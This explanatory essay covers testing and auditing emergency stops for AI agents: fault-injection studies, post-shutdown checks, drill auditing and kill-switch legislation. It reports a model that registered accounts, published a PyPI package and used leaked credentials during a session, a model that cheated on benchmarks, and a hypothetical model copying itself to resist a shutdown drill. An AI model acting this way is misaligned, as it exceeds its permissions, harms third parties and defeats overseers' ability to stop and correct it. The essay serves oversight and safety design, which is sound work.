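A common protection is to make payment orders idempotent, so that sending the same order twice has the same effect as sending it once. The payment system keeps a unique reference for each order and ignores repeats. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the limits of this protection.

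Xu built a small runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, and connected it to a target system that kept a separate record of what actually happened. The agent added alerts, updated support tickets, and moved cases to their next stage. Xu captured 96 language model responses covering 24 invented cases and replayed them so that every version of the runtime received the same instructions. Xu then injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after the action, lost replies, and hard stops, in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

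The full version of the runtime wrote each action in a ledger before sending it, gave it a permanent identifier that let the target reject repeats, and queried the target after a crash to find out what had happened. This last step is called reconciliation. Three simpler versions had none of these features. The results below are per platform.

| What Xu measured | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
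| Actions repeated after a crash or a duplicate request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| Outcome still unknown after a crash that followed the action | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Actions completed at the target but never closed in the ledger | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |

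The paper's title comes from the second row, where the runtime had no reconciliation. The runtime never repeated an action, but it never determined whether the interrupted one had happened. Later trials with lost or delayed replies showed the same pattern.

Xu also tested 100 actions that the agent no longer had authority to take. A version that did not require valid authority carried out all of them, while the versions that required it blocked them all. The simplest of these was no slower. The insurer's stop relies on cancelled keys, so the payment system must check the key on each payment, not only when the agent logs in.

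The full version handled 3 actions a second on Windows, compared with 21 for the simplest version. Three a second is 10,800 an hour, 18 times the claims agent's 600 payments, though the slowdown would matter to a busy online shop. A more serious drawback was that when Xu blocked the runtime from saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it did not mark actions as finished without proof.

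The trials reused 24 cases on one machine per platform, and the target was designed to answer questions about past actions. Xu's percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a real insurer would lose track of a payment. The distinction between preventing repeated actions and finding out what happened should apply to any system that acts on another.

It matters even more in an emergency stop than in an ordinary crash. After a crash, the insurer could resend all five orders and let the payment system ignore the three it had already paid. After a suspected fraud, resending would also release the other two payments, which a suspect agent approved. Staff should look up all five, try to recover any fraudulent payments, and decide again whether to pay the unpaid claims. If they then pay a claim by hand, the new order will have a new reference, so the payment system may not detect a repeat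 payment.

Staff need access that still works after the stop so they can look up the payments. If the insurer's reconciliation program uses the agent's keys, the stop will lock it out, and the status of every open payment will stay unknown, as in Xu's trials without reconciliation. The program should have its own key, which can read payment records but not send money.

The insurer can test this on a copy by stopping the agent at three points: before it sends the order, after it sends the order but before the reply arrives, and after the reply arrives but before it updates the file. A full stop in live service has about a 99% chance of catching at least one payment in the 30-second gap. A test on 5% of claims has only a 22% chance, so a series of small tests could easily pass without catching any payments in that gap.

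### What to check after a stop

Besides open payments, a stopped agent may leave behind credentials it created, jobs it scheduled to run later, or sub-agents it started, which are other agents that do part of its work.

The Mythos 5 incident shows that ending a session does not undo what the model has already done. Before the session ended, the model had registered an email account and a PyPI account, published its package, and used a security company's leaked credentials, none of which depended on it continuing to run. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and only the security company could change the credentials.

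The order of the checks matters because a sub-agent that is still working can open new transactions while staff are sorting out the old ones.

| Check, in order | What the claims agent might leave | How the insurer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A key it created for a new payment route | Ask every system that issues keys for those created since launch, cancel the agent's, and try them |
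| Scheduled jobs | A job that pays approved claims at 6 a.m. | List the jobs on every scheduler, suspend those the agent created, and watch the next run |
| Sub-agents | An agent that is still emailing garages about repair bills | Compare the programs still running with the supplier's usage records |
| Open transactions | Payments sent but not recorded | Compare the payment system's records with the claim files |

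Some payments sit in a queue until the bank's next run, so the insurer may still be able to cancel them if it checks soon enough. It should also repeat the comparison a day later, once any delayed orders have gone through.

In each case, staff should consult the system that received the agent's action instead of relying on the agent's log. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five systems of cooperating agents and removed every direct clue to the fault from the 275 logs. They then asked language models to identify the fault from each log, and the best model was right only 24.8% of the time.

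The hardest fault to identify was a bypassed guardrail, in which a safety check lets through a request it should block. The log shows only that the check passed, so in the insurer's case the entry "fraud check passed" looks the same whether or not the check worked. Comparing the log with one from a normal run of the same task helped with some other faults but not with this one. Human investigators with more time might do better than the models, but they would still need the payment records to know where the money went.

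The insurer can practise these checks during each unannounced 15-minute stop. Before each test, the coordinators could plant a harmless leftover, such as a scheduled job that writes one line to a file, and see whether staff find it before restarting the agent.

### When the backup is an earlier model

If the insurer returns to an earlier model, it may lose safety improvements along with the fault it wants to avoid. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise that led to the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. An operator that went back from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 because of an unrelated defect would return to the higher rate.

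These were hacking exercises, which Anthropic runs without its released models' safeguards, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Although the figures don't predict how often an older model would overpay claims, they show that two versions released close together can differ greatly in a way that tests of speed or accuracy wouldn't reveal. The insurer should therefore give the backup the same safety tests as the current model, and repeat them whenever it adds a new one.

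An older model may be easier to judge, however. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.1 cheated more than Fable 5.2 but behaved almost the same whether or not the prompt mentioned a benchmark. If that holds more widely, an insurer could trust its tests of the older model more, even though the results would be worse.

Protections outside the model may also fail to cover the backup. If the insurer's fraud filter checks only requests addressed to the current model, the backup will run without it. The limit on daily payments will still apply, because the payment system enforces it for every model.

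An earlier model used as a backup may also misuse tools added after it was built. Suppose the model dates from January, and in May the insurer adds a tool that can split a payment between a customer and a garage. The model may put the full amount in both fields, or fail to use the tool and pay the customer everything. The specification requires it to match staff on 97 of 100 past claims, but if all 100 predate the tool, it could pass and still get every garage claim wrong. The insurer should draw the sample from recent claims and let the model use only the tools it has passed tests on. Claims that need any other tool can go to staff, as long as there are fewer than 100 an hour.

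The backup also takes over the stopped agent's unfinished work. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence without the history judged it far better than the copy that had been acting on it for hours. It therefore seems sensible to give the backup each unfinished claim as the customer submitted it, along with the payment system's record of what has been paid, but not the first agent's notes and reasoning. If forged invoices misled the first agent, its notes will contain its reasons for believing them.

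## Judging a developer's tests: evidence and legal duties

An auditor, regulator or customer has to judge a fallback from records kept by a company that usually wants it to pass. Suppose an auditor visits the insurer at the end of the year, and the managers say the full stop passed all 12 of that year's unannounced tests.

### What to ask for

The auditor should first ask for the specification and proof of when it was written. If the insurer set its 30-minute limit after learning that the stop takes 28 minutes, passing the test proves little.

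The auditor also needs every random draw, including those that did not lead to a test, and the name of whoever held them. Office hours make up only 40 of the week's 168 hours, so about 3 of 12 random tests a year should fall in them. Seven or more would do so by chance in only about 1% of years, so the auditor should ask for an explanation if that happens.

The insurer can also prove that nobody picked convenient times for the tests. Before each quarter, its two coordinators choose a long secret number and give the auditor a cryptographic hash of it, which lets the auditor detect any later change to the number without revealing it. The next public lottery draw supplies a second number, which nobody at the insurer can influence. A program then combines both numbers with each hour of the quarter and starts a test whenever the result is divisible by 730, which happens about once a month. After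 the quarter, the coordinators reveal the secret number, and the auditor reruns the program to find any test that the insurer skipped or moved.

The auditor should take the raw times from the systems that recorded them, because summaries can leave out a lot. These times are most useful when compared with those for ordinary alarms. If the duty manager answers tests at 3 a.m. in two minutes but takes eleven to answer other alarms at that hour, somebody has probably been warning her about the tests.

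A year without failures is more suspicious when a company has many fallbacks. The insurer, with a single stop, has a 67% chance of finding nothing in a year at the fault rate used earlier, one fault every two years, if its tests reveal 80% of faults. A company with 20 such fallbacks should find about eight faults a year, and if the faults are independent, it would honestly report none about once in 3,000 years.

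If the insurer began 15 tests, aborted three when they went badly and reported only the 12 that passed, the auditor should probably count the three aborted tests as failures. That would raise the 95% upper bound on the stop's failure probability from 22% to 44%.

Finally, the auditor can check that the test can fail. Without telling the testers, the auditor adds a key to the test copy that the switch does not cancel. If the testers still report a pass, their earlier passes are much weaker evidence.

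| Record to ask for | Sign of a test staged to pass |
|---|---|
| The specification, with its date | Someone relaxed a limit shortly before a pass |
| All random draws, and who held them | The manager responsible for the stop also chose the times |
| Raw times for each step | The insurer supplies only totals |
| The duty list | The same experienced manager was on duty every time |
| Failures, aborted tests and repairs | Engineers repaired the switch the day before a "random" test |
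| Exclusions, with owners and expiry dates | The excluded systems are the ones that change most often |
| Changes since the last test | The version that passed is no longer in service |

A customer usually has less access than an auditor. The insurer cannot inspect its model supplier's machines, but it can negotiate before it signs. TechTarget advises companies to consider intervention capabilities in their contracts with suppliers. The insurer could ask when the supplier last stopped a model in live service, how long that took, and how much notice customers would get. It could also ask to take part in the next test.

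### What developers have published

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 provided for safety drills and recommended at least one a year. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised exercises to test its readiness for incidents, including ones in which it would have to restrict access to a deployed model. Neither document contains the results of a drill. Both companies have since revised these policies, so an auditor should check which promises still apply and then ask for the drill records.

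Anthropic's test of its monitoring is closer to what an auditor needs because it gives a result for one step, detection, and includes the failures. The monitoring missed half of the 40 simulated attacks every time.

Real shutdowns are also evidence. OpenAI's account of July 2026 shows that confirming the shutdown was slow, since the company found one more running version six days after it had reports that everything had shut down. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and later restored them. An auditor could ask for the time between the government's order and the last request that either model answered, and for the same figure from each cloud company that offered the models.

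The June suspension tested only part of the chain. The order came from outside, so nobody at Anthropic had to detect a problem or decide whether it was serious, and the models were not misbehaving.

### What outside assessors could check

A few outsiders now have the access needed for a thorough check. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI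 can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors with this access could run the random draw, sit beside the people on duty during a drill, and copy the times directly from the logs. They could also compare the developer's list of running models with the activity on its machines, and might find a version like the one OpenAI overlooked. The current agreements may or may not cover any of this, depending on their scope.

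These organisations mostly specialise in how models behave, so they are suited to assessing the parts of a fallback that depend on the model. Goodfire, for instance, might look for signs in a model's internal state that it had detected a drill. People who audit data centres or payment systems may be a better choice for checking duty rosters, access keys and restarts. Neither kind of assessor can see how customers coped unless the customers agree.

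Assessors also depend on the companies they assess. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Even a redacted report should therefore state how many drills took place and how many failed, since neither number would help an attacker much.

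Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company that wants its shutdown drills audited will have to write them into the auditor's contract without waiting for the standards.

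### The AI Kill Switch Act

No part of the Accord is law. The most detailed federal proposal on shutdown is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and that Lieu, its sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

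The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also mentions throttling. In the sponsor's copy of the bill, however, the department must only consider requiring throttling and the ability to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

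The duty applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The insurer would be exempt because it uses its agent only for its own claims. A new model could be exempt too. If the department treated each model as a separate technology, Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, would have no revenue from the previous year to count. The department could close this gap, because the bill lets it revise the definitions every year.

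The bill does not require a company to test its switch before an emergency, and it provides for verification only after the department has ordered the company to act. The department may issue an order once it has determined that a covered incident has occurred. The company must then confirm that it has carried out the order, and the department checks this through an audit, technical records or an inspection.

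The department might find ways around this. It could write tests into its rules by arguing that nobody can "maintain" a capability without testing it, though a company could challenge that reading in court. It must also publish voluntary standards for shutdown, which could recommend drills. It could subpoena the records of any tests a company had run. Customers would not see them, because the bill exempts from freedom-of-information requests the nonpublic information that companies submit.

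One clause of the bill weakens the incentive to test. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that tests its switch, finds a defect and repairs it. But a company that never tests has the same protection, because its 30 days don't begin until it discovers the defect. Read literally, the clause would even excuse a company whose switch failed during a real emergency, if it repaired the switch within a month. Legislators could limit the protection to defects that companies find through their own tests.

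### Whether a live test is "structured testing"

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." The bill does not define structured testing, but it defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses an adversarial method to find flaws.

Suppose a developer runs a drill in which it stops a model in live service without warning the staff on duty, and the model interferes by starting a copy of itself elsewhere. In ordinary operation, this would be a covered incident. The company would have to report it within 15 days, and the department could order a shutdown. If the drill counts as structured testing, the company does not have to report the interference and the department cannot act on it.

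The bill's wording gives some support to counting the drill as structured testing. The bill makes a controlled environment an extra condition for red-teaming, so structured testing presumably includes some tests outside a controlled environment. A drill with a written plan, abort conditions and a recorded draw also has plenty of structure, whether or not the duty manager knows about it.

On the other hand, courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific term next to it, so "other structured testing" could mean only tests that resemble red-teaming. A drill in live service might not qualify, because live service is hardly a controlled environment. Real customers are using the system during the drill and would suffer if it went wrong.

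The first reading seems slightly stronger, but its result is worse because a company could keep quiet about the most alarming thing a live test can reveal. The second would make some companies reluctant to run live tests. Broadband Breakfast notes that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also began inside a test, involving an unreleased OpenAI model. It is unclear whether the exclusion would still apply once the models had reached another company's systems.

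A better definition would separate the staged event from the system's response to it. The drill itself would not be an incident if the company had recorded a plan beforehand. Any interference with the stop, and any harm beyond the plan's limits, would be treated as it would be outside a test. Requiring the plan in advance would also prevent a company from relabelling an accident as a test.

### California's proposals

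California has come closer to requiring tests. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to implement shutdown capabilities, according to the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 18 September 2026 he signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which directed a state agency to study several possible changes to the law. One was to make developers of the most advanced models build a kill switch, and to have an independent verification organisation check "on an ongoing basis" that it works. Another would place such organisations inside developers' laboratories.

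The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost lists a requirement that developers of large systems demonstrate they can shut down models in emergencies. Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

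A demonstration is more than H.R. 9917 requires, but it could be a single test held when few people are using the system. The order's phrase "on an ongoing basis" matters more, because a model update could break a switch a week after it passed. Legislators would still have to decide how often to run the checks, whether to run them in live service, and who chooses the time.

The recommendations also address the pressure that Saurous described. The state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning auditors to companies itself. None of this can happen quickly, as the order gives the state agency until 1 May 2027 just to publish the application criteria for verification organisations.

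Congress could also limit what California may require. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as third-party audits. An outline of 19 November would instead preserve state laws that are more protective. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned blog post, describes another outline from the same day, for a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The post advises companies to run a discussion exercise and then, where feasible, a live drill without waiting for final texts, and to keep the results, including failures.

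### European rules for AI and for trading

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them and bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or to decide who gets public benefits. This requirement does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

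Article 14 does not require drills. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics chosen in advance, before the systems go into service. The tests must cover the Act's other requirements for these systems, including the ability to stop the system. A provider could comply by testing thoroughly before launch and still miss the second set of keys that someone adds the following March. These requirements may not apply to the insurer, because the only insurance uses on the Act's high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

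The EU is much more explicit about algorithmic trading, in which programs send orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues. Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to have "kill functionality," the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so a switch that cancels only the orders the firm knows about does not comply.

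Article 10 of the regulation requires the firm to check, as part of an annual self-assessment, that its systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand heavy traffic. The tests must use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Article 14 separately requires an annual test of business continuity arrangements, which include a policy for using the kill functionality and arrangements for shutting algorithms down. The firm's risk managers write a validation report. Its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior managers approve it. The directive behind the regulation lets supervisors ask for details of the tests.

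This duty to test has a fixed interval and a minimum load. But Article 10 also requires firms to run the stress tests so that they "do not affect the production environment," which is nearly the opposite of the approach in recovery-oriented computing. The restriction makes sense for a stock market, where one firm's mistake can move prices for everybody within seconds. But it also means the tests cannot show whether the switch works with the keys, network routes and staff of an ordinary trading day.

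An AI rule could copy the requirement that trading firms test at twice their recent peak load. Such tests teach a firm something about the kind of overload that overwhelmed Amazon's caches and delayed Waymo's remote workers. For the insurer, twice its usual load is 2,000 claims an hour, and its staff can take only 100. The insurer doesn't need a live test to know that its staff couldn't keep up, but the rule would require it to write down its plan for the other 1,900.

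### Whether live tests should be compulsory

A company that sets its own testing schedule will mostly consider its own losses. By the earlier formula for the cheapest interval, a developer that would bear only a hundredth of the damage from a failed stop will test a tenth as often as it would if it bore all the damage.

This argument is incomplete because customers also bear part of the cost of each test. If a developer ignored 99% of the damage from a failed stop and 99% of the cost of testing, the two omissions would cancel out and it would still choose the right interval between tests. The argument for a legal duty is therefore strongest where a failure would harm many people who are not customers, such as when a model breaks into other companies' systems.

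Compulsory tests would also address a weakness that Colgan and colleagues find in current proposals, which concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions officials would have to answer before issuing a shutdown order, such as where the incident comes from, who controls the right switch, how to reach that person, and how to verify the result. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consult two other senior officials before issuing the order. A drill is an inexpensive way to find out whether these steps take an hour or a week.

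The most serious objection to shutdown drills is disruption. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. H.R. 9917 directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure from restricting or stopping a system, and a drill can pose the same risk. A hospital that relies on a model to sort urgent referrals, for example, has not agreed to lose access to it during a drill.

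A test's effects depend largely on how the developer divides the outage among customers. If it rejects 5% of every customer's requests for an hour, the insurer's staff receive about 50 extra claims and can handle them. If it instead cuts off one customer in 20 completely, and the insurer is among them, 900 claims pile up and the agent takes four and a half hours to clear them. Only the second design tests whether customers can cope without the model. A law could require the first design for all customers and the second only for those who have agreed to it. It could exempt hospitals and similar services until they have passed planned tests of their own backups.

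Some critics object to the kill switch itself. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes requiring one, and Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for one in September 2026. A switch that can stop a widely used model is a tempting target for attackers. Frequent drills increase the danger if they give more people access to the switch, but they can also reveal that a former employee still has access.

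In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues in another Lawfare article that the United States has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). His example is the June order against Anthropic, which rested on export-control law.

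These concerns also apply to tests. An official who could order a live test at any time could punish a company by stopping its best model during a product launch and calling it a drill. Legislators can prevent this by separating the power to test from the power to stop a model. The law would set the number of tests per year and the maximum interruption, an independent organisation would run the random draw, and officials would only practise their own part in carrying out an order.

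A compulsory test can also become a formality. If a company pays a large fine for every failed test, it will design tests it is sure to pass, and its record will look excellent. A duty to test would probably work better if companies were penalized for skipping tests, hiding failures or leaving faults unrepaired, but not for a failed test alone.

Legislators could reasonably start with the least harmful part of the test. A developer can test a shutdown order, from the first phone call to the proof that every copy has stopped, within minutes, at a random hour and on a small share of its traffic. The case for making this compulsory is already fairly good, but a compulsory full shutdown is much harder to justify until customers have shown that they can manage without the model for an hour or two.
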